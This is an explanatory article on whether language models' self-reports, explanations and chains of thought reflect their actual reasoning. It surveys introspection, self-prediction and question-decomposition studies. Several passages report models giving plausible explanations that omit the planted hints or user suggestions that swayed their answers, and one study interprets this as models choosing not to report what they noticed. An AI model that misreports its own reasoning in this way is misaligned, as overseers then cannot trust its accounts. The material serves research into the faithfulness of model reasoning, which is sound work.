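# Prompting Language Models to Report on Their Own Reasoning: Subquestions, Follow-ups and Repeated Queries

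## What it means to ask a model about its own reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The finished program can converse about almost anything, including itself. Users often ask it why it gave an answer, how sure it is, or what state it is in. The replies are fluent and tend to sound like a person's, so it is easy to forget that they may not be true. To get better replies, researchers have tried splitting the task into smaller questions, supplying background first, asking follow-up questions, and repeating the original question.

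Asking a model directly why it gave an answer may not reveal what influenced it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gave small language models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence attributing a wrong answer to a domain expert. Over 2,116 questions, this sentence raised the rate at which three models chose the wrong answer it named by 64 to 68 percentage points, from a baseline near 22 percent. Eftekharizadeh then asked each model why it had chosen its answer. Three of the four models tested gave the expert as the reason in at most 1.8 percent of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent. The explanations were limited to 48 tokens, which may have cut off a few mentions of the expert. A search through all 8,464 explanations found only eight mentions that the first count had missed.

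These models are tiny by current standards, and bigger ones may be harder to sway. *Lie to Me* (2026) used different hints and questions, and found that hints moved twelve open-weight reasoning models to the hinted answer 20 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the model. Larger models do not obviously explain themselves more accurately, though. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to explain their misjudgements of authors' ages, and the model that described its bias most fluently was the one whose judgements the bias affected most.

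### How a model produces an answer, and then an account of it

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each token with a forward pass, in which it turns the tokens so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The last layer outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. The numbers that the layers compute are the model's internal activations. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next token. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that this includes the response so far.

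When a model explains an answer it has already given, it generates the explanation in new forward passes. As Eftekharizadeh points out, nothing guarantees that these passes draw on whatever drove the decision. The model may construct a plausible explanation from the question and the answer alone.

The turns of a conversation with a model are less connected than the experience of chatting suggests. At each turn, the software supplies the whole conversation again, and the model works from that. OpenAI accordingly bills developers for all the earlier input tokens at every turn. Recomputing everything would be slow, so in practice the software caches earlier results. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer computes two vectors from its activations at each token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to draw on earlier ones. The cache stores these pairs.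 In Raschka's example, a model that has processed "Time flies" and goes on to "fast" computes a key and a value for the new word and leaves the earlier pairs unchanged. It can do so because a token's activations depend only on the text up to that token. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) derives this property from the way these models mask out later words. In ordinary use, then, the cache holds exactly what the model would compute if it processed the same text from the start.

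An earlier computation can affect a later report through the text it produced and through the activations cached from that text. The cache includes activations from the point where the model settled on its answer, so a later pass could draw on them. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) isolated the cache's effect. They added a pattern to a model's activations while it processed a first exchange with fixed wording, then removed the pattern before asking the model whether anything had been added. Because the wording gave no clue, any signal in the answer had to come through the cache, and they found such a signal with some prompts.

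Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that comes before the final answer. This reasoning may no longer be in the context when the user asks about it. By default, Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the context on its newer models and removes it on older ones. Removing the text also removes the activations that went with it. The model then processes the visible answer as though no reasoning had preceded it, and can only reconstruct that reasoning when asked about it.

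### Self-report, introspection and confabulation

A self-report is a statement, true or false, that a model makes about its own reasoning, states, knowledge or behaviour. A self-report counts as introspection only if it is accurate because it depends causally on the internal state it describes. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a similar definition and gives an example that fails it. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model produced six lines of verse and a six-step process, from brainstorming to a revision stage in which it said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They judge that the account most probably imitates the many published human descriptions of writing in the model's training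 data.

Confabulation is giving a plausible account of one's own reasoning that is not drawn from that reasoning. The word comes from neuropsychology, and *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) notes that the patients it first described were not lying, because they believed their explanations. Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977 that healthy people do something similar, giving plausible reasons for their choices that do not match how they made them.

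Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. It applies both to a chain of thought and to an explanation given afterwards. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help cause it, so it may be faithful simply because the model uses what it has written, without any self-examination. An explanation written after the answer cannot be faithful in this way, because it played no part in producing the answer.

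The most demanding of these terms is privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outsider with the same inputs and records lacks. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, treats a model as having privileged access if it explains itself better than a second model can explain it, where the second model has the same training and computing resources and can use the first model's inputs and outputs. The comparison matters because a model could correctly report a pattern it noticed in its own past answers, but anyone else with those answers could do the same. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found such an advantage, even over more capable outsiders, after training the models specifically to describe their own internals. How much access an ordinary chat model has when someone simply asks it remains an open question.

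### Four criteria for introspection

The most explicit standard comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, who tested Anthropic's Claude models. A model's description of its internal state has to meet four conditions:

1. Accuracy: the description is true. A model that claims knowledge it does not have fails here.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer because training taught it the phrase is accurate without being grounded.
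3. Internality: the influence does not run through text the model has already produced. A model that reads its own strange earlier replies and concludes that somebody has tampered with it has drawn an inference any reader could draw.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model registers the fact about its state internally before or while reporting it. If an experimenter stimulates activations that push a model towards the word "love" and it completes the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word, the push alone explains the result.

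Definitions of introspection differ on internality. In Comșa and Shanahan's positive example, a Gemini model running at low sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choice is, correctly inferred from the consistency of its recent replies that its temperature was low. They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting caused the report. Lindsey's third criterion excludes it because the cause ran through visible text. The stricter rule seems more useful for judging prompting methods. Several of them, including follow-up questions and subquestions, show the model more of its own words, and under a lenient definition a better reading of those words would count as self-knowledge.

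Experimenters can apply the criterion by choosing when to ask a question. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) alters a model's internal computation and asks about it at different times: before the model has written anything, after a task with the task and output still in context, or after the task with both removed. Comparing the last two separates the effect of delay from the effect of the model reading its own work. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) keeps the visible text constant, varies the hidden state, and scores only the first token of the reply, so that the model cannot pick up hints from earlier parts of its own answer.

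The fourth criterion remains the hardest to test. Lindsey does not claim to have shown it directly and relies on the form of the question. A model asked whether it notices an unexpected thought has to answer yes or no before it can name the thought, and making the model more likely to say "love" would not by itself produce a yes.

### What the model can read when it reports

The prompting techniques differ mostly in what they put into the context, or keep out of it.

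| Technique | What the questioner does | What the model can read when it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Subquestions in one context (chain-of-thought decomposition) | Has the model write subquestions and answers in sequence | The original question, any hint in it, and every earlier subanswer |
| Subquestions in separate contexts (factored decomposition) | Puts each subquestion in a fresh context, then has the model combine the answers | For each part, that subquestion alone; at the end, the collected answers |
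| Background text before the question | Adds a document, for instance on how models work | The question and the document, including phrases it could repeat |
| Narrower question forms | Asks for yes or no, a number, or a choice from a list | The same text as for an open question, plus the options |
| Follow-up question | Asks something further after an answer | The question, the answer, and the reasoning if the service keeps it |
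| Repeats in fresh contexts | Asks the same question many times from scratch | The question only |
| Repeats during a conversation | Asks the same question at successive points | Everything so far, including its own earlier replies |

A model's answer to a follow-up question can reveal little about how it produced its first answer. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, placed misleading hints in exam questions for eleven models. Under ordinary instructions, their written reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of trials, yet when Mehta asked directly whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4 percent of the time. Mehta reads this as evidence that the models perceived the hints and chose not to report them. But the hint was still in the context when Mehta asked the second question, so a model could have found it then and correctly said yes, whether or not it had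 noticed the hint the first time.

Asking the same question in several fresh contexts tests reliability, or whether the model gives the same answer each time. A stock explanation learned in training would pass this test easily, so an outside check is needed to establish validity, or whether the answer is about the reasoning in question. Repeating the question within a single conversation is a poor test even of reliability, because the model can copy its earlier answer. Separate contexts prevent copying, but they also remove access to the original computation. A model asked in a new session why it gave yesterday's answer has no cached activations from yesterday, and unless someone pastes in the old text, it has no record of that answer either.

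Splitting a task into subquestions differs slightly from follow-ups and repeated queries because it changes how the model reaches its answer as well as what it reports. If an expert's opinion is left out of the contexts where the model answers the subquestions, it cannot sway those answers. The written steps may therefore be more faithful to the model's actual process, even though the model is no better at introspection.

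### How researchers check the reports

As Lindsey argues, researchers can't tell from conversation alone whether a model's report is introspective, because a good confabulation reads the same. Omissions are also inconclusive. If a prompt includes a sentence citing an expert and the model's explanation never mentions the expert, the model may have ignored the sentence while writing the explanation, or the sentence may have influenced the explanation without appearing in it. Researchers therefore look for a fact about the model that they can establish without relying on its report.

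One way to test a model's account of its reasoning is to alter the written reasoning and then ask about the result. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a sentence into a model's chain of thought telling it to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists. They did the same for fifty such lists. The expected name appeared in more than 99 percent of lists made without the insertion, which cut that share by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the wording. Because the researchers had written the cause themselves, they could ask why the name was missing and check whether the model's explanation mentioned the inserted sentence. Most explanations did not mention it.

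Concept injection, the method Lindsey used, plants a state directly in the model's activations. The experimenter adds a pattern that represents a known concept, then asks the model what it detects. The experimenter knows the right answer and can directly test whether the model's report is grounded in its internal state, but the test puts the model in a situation that never occurs in normal use.

Researchers can also read an unmodified model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier or direction that picks out one property. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used this method to predict a model's final answer before the model had written any reasoning, and pushing the activations along the same direction made the model change its answer. But finding information inside a model does not show that a report uses it. Eftekharizadeh's probes identified almost perfectly which option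 the expert had named, and in one model, editing the activations along that direction shifted the explanation's next-word probabilities. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert, reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the shift.

The remaining test compares the report with the model's behaviour. The experimenter asks a model how it decides, or has it forecast its own output (self-prediction), then runs it many times and counts how often its behaviour matches the report. This works on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, and it catches false reports with little effort. A correct report is harder to interpret, because the model may have guessed from general knowledge of how such models behave. To check this, the experimenter has to give a second model the same information and see whether it predicts the first model's behaviour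 equally well.

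## What a single question can reach

Self-prediction is a good test of how much one question can get from a model, because the answers are easy to check. But a wrong prediction does not always mean that the model lacks self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) lists the points at which a self-report can go wrong. The researcher has to put what they want to know into words. The model has to interpret those words, draw on what information it has about itself, and phrase an answer, which the researcher then turns into a prediction. Chance and context also affect the behaviour itself, and the researcher may score it badly.

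Better wording can fix a misreading, and so can a clearer answer format when the reply is vague. It is harder to improve how well a model draws on information about itself, because the model's design limits this. A model that has to answer at once must compute everything the answer requires in a single forward pass, with a fixed number of layers, before it produces the first token of its reply.

### Forecasts without written reasoning

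Much of the later work on self-prediction starts from an experiment that Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported in *Looking Inward*. They asked a model hypothetical questions about its own responses, such as what the second character of its response would be if someone asked it to complete a certain sentence. In a separate context, at temperature zero, they gave the same model the prompt directly and recorded its response. They asked about a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the hypothetical and just answer the prompt. Other properties included whether a number would be even and whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without any chain of thought.

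Untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common response. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on about 30,000 examples that paired hypothetical questions with the correct property of the model's real answers. They trained on six kinds of task and tested on six others, keeping the properties the same. For example, a model might learn to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions, then be tested on predicting the second character of its answer when asked for the next animal in a sequence. On the new tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

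Some of that rise may have occurred because trained models seldom refused to answer. Untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and Binder and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong forecast.

Their comparison with an outsider largely avoids this problem, because they trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour as Llama had received. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. In the other direction, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 percent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 percent of the time. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model they tested, had an advantage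 of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

Two other results are hard to explain by memorised facts. The training examples recorded only each model's most likely answer, yet the trained models' forecasts also reflected how often they gave less likely answers. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, a well-calibrated forecast of the second character gives "a" a probability of 70 percent. On a task like this, training Llama to predict itself cut the average error in its probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-prediction training cut it only to 21.3.

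Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions about itself would change when its behaviour did. They took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any hypothetical questions. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. If the model had only been repeating facts learned in the first round of training, it should have kept predicting its old answers.

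The method failed on longer outputs. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write, whether a film review would be positive, or how long a response would be. The trained GPT-4o could not predict even the third word of a response. Models were also no better than outsiders at predicting whether a user's doubts would make the models change an answer.

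### Simulating an answer internally

Binder and colleagues suggest that the successful forecasts come from self-simulation, in which the model first works out internally what it would have said, then works out the relevant property of that answer. In their example, the model is asked what the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount" would be. Partway through its layers, the model arrives at "Fuji", the word it would have written next. Later layers extract the second character, and the model outputs "u" without ever writing "Fuji".

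This hypothesis about what happens inside the models is based only on their behaviour, but it fits how they work. A language model predicts the next word as it reads, so its activations at "Mount" may already favour "Fuji" before it reaches the question about characters. Blandfort and Pawar offer a similar explanation for how well the training works. If the information is already in the activations, training only has to connect it to the output.

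A long response is harder for a model to predict in a single forward pass. A 500-word story takes hundreds of passes, and each depends on the words that earlier passes produced. The main character's name may depend on an opening sentence that the model has not yet written. To predict the name, the model would have to do the work of many passes in one, with the same number of layers it has for any other question.

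Length may not be the only obstacle. Some features of a long text could be settled before the model starts writing, and one pass might then be enough to report them. For example, a model trained on many texts about a film might be set to recommend it from the outset. But the sample prompt in *Looking Inward* required strong approval or disapproval of an obscure and perhaps invented Peruvian drama. The model would have had little basis for either, so chance details of the wording could have determined its verdict as it wrote.

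Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training on four newer models and again found that forecasts of single answers improved, from 45.8 to 73.6 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and from 34.2 to 70.2 percent for Qwen3-30B. But the training barely changed how accurately the models estimated their own general tendencies. Llama's estimates of how often it behaved in certain ways correlated at 0.18 with its measured behaviour before training and 0.19 afterwards.

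Their proposed explanation is that a single answer is present in the pass that produces it, whereas a rate describes how the model responds across many situations and is not present in any one pass. They have not tested this inside a model. If it is right, a model asked "How often do you do this?" cannot look up the answer internally, even if it can forecast its next reply well.

### The dilemma of decomposition

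The natural remedy is to let the model write down the intermediate step. A questioner could ask it to complete "Near the summits of Mount" and then give the second character of what it wrote. Once the model writes "Fuji", that word is in the context for the next pass. The model no longer has to work out the word and its second character together, so it should answer about as accurately as it spells. The same approach works for the story, which the model writes before naming the main character.

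But any reader can now answer too. GPT-4o predicted Llama's responses poorly, yet given "Fuji", it could answer "u" as easily as Llama could. Llama's answer is now more accurate, but it is no longer evidence that Llama knows anything about itself that others do not.

The main dilemma in using subquestions to improve self-reports is that each written step gives the model more computation but also gives everyone else more to read. An increase in accuracy therefore doesn't show an increase in introspection, because the steps may have improved accuracy by making introspection unnecessary. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what the model will do. Binder and colleagues point out that the practical way to learn how a model would respond to a prompt is to run the prompt.

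The dilemma is sharpest when the written text settles the question. It is less sharp when the questioner wants to know why the model chose Fuji and not Everest, because an outsider learns little from the word "Fuji", and an accurate answer could still require access to the model's internal state. Writing one answer also reveals little about the alternatives. The model that says "cat", "bear" or "bat" might write "bear" and conclude that its second character is "e", even though "a" is more than twice as likely.

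Blandfort and Pawar have some direct evidence that extra reasoning helps models predict their own behaviour without adding self-knowledge. They showed three frontier models the exact questions from a set of behavioural tests and asked them to forecast their own results, with and without reasoning first. Reasoning improved the forecasts of two of the three. It also improved the models' forecasts about capable AI agents in general, so they were probably getting better at predicting how any assistant would respond to the questions.

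Subquestions could still help locate a failure. Blandfort and Pawar suggest making a model write its answer to a test question before it forecasts its behaviour, to find out whether it can simulate itself but does not do so unprompted. They also suggest asking the model for an overall rate and comparing that with the average of its answers to separate questions about each item. Better results from the separate questions would indicate that the model has the information but has trouble combining it. They have not yet run either experiment.

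### Restricting reasoning and self-observation

One response to the dilemma is to withhold the extra steps. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) proposed training models on many questions about themselves that researchers can check, in the hope that the resulting skill would extend to questions researchers cannot check, such as whether a model feels pain. The training would be of little use if models learned to answer from outside data, such as documents describing their abilities or design, or by observing their own output, so Perez and Long want to limit both sources of information.

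A model asked how much it knows about a topic, for example, should estimate its competence from the knowledge itself, not by writing many answers and judging them. To encourage this, Perez and Long suggest limiting how much computation the model can do before it answers, for instance by allowing less step-by-step thinking. They make an exception for some questions about internal processes, where the model may have to perform a task to have a process to report on.

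That exception is hard to apply in an ordinary conversation. Once a model has done the task in writing, its words are in the context, and the questioner can't easily tell whether it is reporting on the process or interpreting the text. Perez and Long propose a control that might help, which is to train one version of a model on questions about itself and another on similar questions about the world. For example, "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" would be replaced with a question about average accuracy in general. They would then compare how likely the two versions are to claim a given state, and ask the model follow-up questions about what it meant and how it knew.

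Binder and colleagues banned written reasoning in their experiment, a version of the restriction Perez and Long wanted, and this made the results easier to interpret. But the trained skill did not generalize far. On a benchmark of models' knowledge about themselves and their circumstances, self-prediction training raised GPT-4o's score for predicting tokens, a task that closely resembles the training, from 0.26 to 0.41. Its overall score went from 0.47 to 0.48, and a control model trained on similar tasks without self-prediction reached 0.49. Together with the flat results for general tendencies, this counts against the hope that practice on questions with known answers will produce reliable reports about pain or desire.

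### Letting the model observe itself

Comșa and Shanahan instead allow a model to learn about itself from what it writes, as in their example of a model estimating its own sampling temperature. Getting a usable answer took several attempts. When they asked Gemini Pro 1.0 only to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it had no such setting, and sometimes answered as if the question were about body temperature. It gave some correct answers after they told it that it was a language model and did have the setting.

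Comșa and Shanahan got better results by asking the model to write a short sentence about elephants, then judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and correctly answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "love hidden in quivering scents", and correctly answered "HIGH". The background information corrected a misunderstanding, and the writing task gave the model some evidence. Comșa and Shanahan use these examples to illustrate a concept and did not measure accuracy, which they say varied.

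Comșa and Shanahan also worry that the model that reports may not be the one that did the writing. Because a model works only from its context, a developer could give one model's conversation to another, and the second would continue as if it had written the earlier replies. A report about an earlier turn might then describe the work of a different system. To reduce this risk, they asked for the sentence and the judgement in a single response, which they treat as the work of one entity.

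When one prompt asks for a sentence and a judgment of it, the same model at the same setting produces both, unless someone inserts words into the response, as Hao and colleagues did. Asking for both at once does not give the model better access to how it wrote the sentence, or answer the objection that another reader could judge the sentence equally well.

### Comparing the report with an outsider's inference

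Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, make that objection with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person correctly says they have a fever. Their temperature caused the report, so the report would pass Comșa and Shanahan's test, but most people would not call it introspection.

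Song and colleagues propose a stricter standard. A process counts as introspection only if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process may make mistakes, as long as an outsider with the same resources would make more. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with unlimited resources could study all of a model's activations and perhaps recover anything the model could report. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) has since drawn on this work for its own strict definition of privileged access.

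In their first study, Song and colleagues repeated the elephant experiment on two GPT and two Gemini models. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the true setting. Their reports were based on the sentence's style, which the prompt had largely determined.

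The second study compared three ways of judging whether a sentence was written at a clearly low or clearly high temperature. The model that wrote the sentence judged it immediately, the same model judged it in a separate context, or a different model judged it. Models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did, and none did better than chance.

These results undermine the temperature case, but they are weaker evidence about introspection in general. If nobody can infer the temperature from the sentence, the comparison shows only that the writer has no other source of information about it. There is little reason to expect one, because the software applies the temperature to the model's output probabilities after the layers have run, so the network never computes the setting. Asking about a fact that does affect the layers would be a fairer test.

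It is also unclear what the standard allows the outsider to do. Someone who wants to know the second character of Llama's answer can run Llama on the prompt, which takes about as much compute as asking Llama to predict it. On a strict reading, Binder and colleagues' models would then fail the test, yet Song and colleagues cite the Binder result as evidence of privileged access.

The standard is easier to apply to subquestions, because an experimenter can give the whole exchange, including the subanswers, to another model of similar ability and see whether it answers the final question as well as the first model did.

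### Comparing a model with its near relatives

The result can depend on which outside model is used for comparison. Llama and GPT-4o had different designs and training data, so Llama may have predicted Llama better just because no other model in the comparison was as similar to it. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tried to separate self-access from similarity. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and did not train them in self-prediction. Some were closely related, such as versions of the same model whose training started from different random values.

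Their first experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, where one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. For each pair, they measured a model's preference directly as the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model about grammaticality, using eight different prompts, and calculated its preference from the probabilities of the possible replies. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. Because similar models have similar probabilities, the match also had to be better than similarity alone would predict.

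A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a version trained from a different random start. The analysis used 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5 percent of the models disagreed. The correlation between answers and probabilities never went above 0.25, even within one model. The models judged grammar well by both methods, so they had understood the questions. In a second experiment, the models were asked which of two words better continued a passage, a task closer to their training. This experiment used 1,000 items each of Wikipedia text, news, grammatical nonsense and random words, and again found no advantage for a model judging itself.

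This does not overturn Binder and colleagues' result, because their models were trained in self-prediction, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the difference between the two studies. The language study does show that beating a dissimilar model is weak evidence that a model uses its internal states. But failing to beat a near-copy does not mean that the model ignores those states, since an exact copy would by definition do as well as the original.

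Lindsey concludes from the two studies that a model does predict itself better than other models predict it, because it has access to the abstractions it has learned, but that this does not show it is aware of its own processing. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also accept that self-simulation gives a model privileged access but deny that this is introspection in the strong sense. They point out that a model also uses its hidden states when it classifies the sentiment of a review, and nobody concludes that it is examining them. Their standard, like Lindsey's fourth criterion, requires the model to represent its own states. A model that computes "Fuji" and then "u" may only be performing two ordinary steps.

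### More recent tests

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison between self-trained and outside models, this time with forecasts of how a change to the prompt would affect a model's behaviour. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Training improved the forecasts substantially, but in both cases the outsider did as well as the model itself. Both models are small, and the weakest model in Binder and colleagues' experiments also had almost no advantage over an outsider.

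Evidence on the other side comes from IntrospectBench, a set of 796 test items that Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) describe in *Me, Myself, and π*. They tested models without special training and prohibited written reasoning in the forecasts. The benchmark has four tasks:

- Predicting a particular word of a response. The main text describes words up to the tenth, but the appendix lists only the first three.
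- Predicting which option the model will favour in an ethical dilemma after it has reasoned at length.
- Identifying which of several similar prompts produced a response.
- Writing clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of the model then has to guess.

Across all tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Scores in word prediction ranged from 38.2 to 60.4 percent, but every model scored above 90 percent on the clues, which leaves little room to detect an advantage. Naphade and colleagues compared each model with the average of other models and did not adjust for similarity, so the objection from the language study applies here too.

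Naphade and colleagues used ethical dilemmas to test whether a model can predict in a single pass what it would conclude after long reasoning. They generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. For each dilemma, they averaged a model's probabilities for the two options over ten rounds of written reasoning. They then asked the model, without reasoning, either for its immediate view or for a forecast of what it would conclude after reasoning. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its reasoned conclusions than its immediate views were. The researchers take this as definitive evidence that models have access to their long-term behaviour.

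The way they measured closeness leaves room for a simpler explanation. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a forecast *q* with the actual probabilities *p*:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

A lower value means a closer match, and the measure heavily penalises misplaced confidence. Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to give the two options 60 and 40 percent, while its immediate view is 95 and 5. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 0.56. A forecast of 50 and 50, which carries no information about the dilemma, has a divergence of only 0.02. A model could therefore score much better at predicting itself merely because the request for a forecast made it more cautious.

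Naphade and colleagues' analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, is compatible with this. When they asked for a forecast, the model spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma at one late layer. Transferring that attention pattern to runs where they had asked for its immediate view reproduced 23.9 percent of the change in the model's preference between the options. They suggest that the wider attention leads to more careful analysis, as written reasoning would. If so, the prompt may have made the model think harder about the dilemma without giving it any insight into its future reasoning. Asking a second model to forecast GPT-5.2's conclusions, using the same prompt and dilemmas, would help distinguish between these two explanations.

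## Experiments that split a question into subquestions

Researchers have mostly tested subquestions on factual questions, not on questions about the model itself. They check whether the reasoning a model writes down produces its answer.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports the main experiment, an attempt to fix two faults that recent studies had found in chains of thought.

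### Biased reasoning and ignored reasoning

Turpin and colleagues (2023) had demonstrated the first fault, biased reasoning. They wrote prompts that favoured a particular option, for example by including a suggestion from the user or worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). Models often chose the favoured option and wrote reasoning that justified it without mentioning the suggestion or the pattern.

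The second fault is ignored reasoning, where the written steps have little effect on the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this by editing the chains of thought of a 175-billion-parameter model. They either cut the reasoning short or put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. The model's answer clearly depended on the written steps in one algebra problem. In the problem, 30 percent of a fictional people own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four, so 7.2 percent own at least four. When the researchers changed 24 percent to 20 percent in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent.

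The full chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest of those sets, the model scored 96 percent with or without reasoning, so the extra steps were of little use. But the benefit to accuracy only partly explains the differences between tasks. On a logic test, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42 to 43 percent, yet truncating it changed the model's answers more than on any other task except algebra.

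Lanham and colleagues use each of these tests to rule out one kind of failure. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is removed, the model had probably reached it before writing the reasoning. If the answer changes, the model used the reasoning, but it may also have used something the reasoning leaves out.

### Three ways to write out the reasoning

In one of Radhakrishnan and colleagues' examples, the question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons in free prose and then picks yes or no. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes a subquestion about when The Shins formed and answers 1996, writes another about Paramore and answers 2004, and then picks yes, all in one context.

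Factored decomposition uses several contexts:

1. The model reads the original question and lists subquestions, some of which may refer to the answers to others.
2. The software puts each subquestion that can already stand alone into a fresh context, where the model answers it without seeing the original question.
3. The model receives these answers and updates its list, copying, deleting or rewriting the subquestions that remain.
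4. The second and third steps repeat until the model signals that it has enough information.
5. The model sees the original question again, along with all the subquestions and their answers, and chooses an option.

The question about the bands needs only one round, because neither date depends on the other. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also ask whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. Here the model may have to establish that Scooby-Doo is a Great Dane before it can generate a subquestion about the size of an average Great Dane.

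The separate contexts are meant to block biased reasoning. Suppose the user says they think the answer is no. In a single context, that remark could influence the dates the model gives for each band. A context containing only a question about The Shins leaves out the user's opinion. But the remark is still visible when the model chooses its subquestions and combines the answers, so it can affect either step.

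### What the 2023 tests found

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model from that year. They took 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four sets. Two sets require several steps of reasoning, one covers elementary science, and one covers common misconceptions.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
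|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation sensitivity | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Accuracy lost when every worked example has the answer (A) | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | none (a gain of 2.1) |

The model scored 79.7 percent when given worked examples but no chance to reason. Factored decomposition therefore kept about a third of the accuracy that a chain of thought added. It sometimes failed because the model wrote subquestions that made no sense outside the original context, then asked them again without fixing them.

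For the truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning after each step and asked for an answer. If *m(f)* is the percentage of cases in which the model gives its original answer after seeing a fraction *f* of the reasoning, the score is the area between that curve and 100:

S = ∫₀¹ (100 − m(f)) df

A model whose answers never depended on its reasoning would score zero. A score of 20.5 means roughly that shortening the reasoning changed the answer a fifth of the time, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut it. Writing subquestions in one context barely changed this score, while answering them in separate contexts nearly doubled it.

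The planted-mistake test gave a different pattern. At three random points in each piece of reasoning, the researchers had the model add an error to one step, regenerate the remaining steps, and answer again. Using subquestions in a single context was enough to triple the share of answers that changed. This may be because the final answer depends directly on each subanswer. For example, if the list gives 2006 as the year The Shins formed, the comparison with Paramore is reversed. In free prose, a model may more easily notice the error and correct it. The test would count that correction as ignoring the reasoning, although it is a sensible way to use it.

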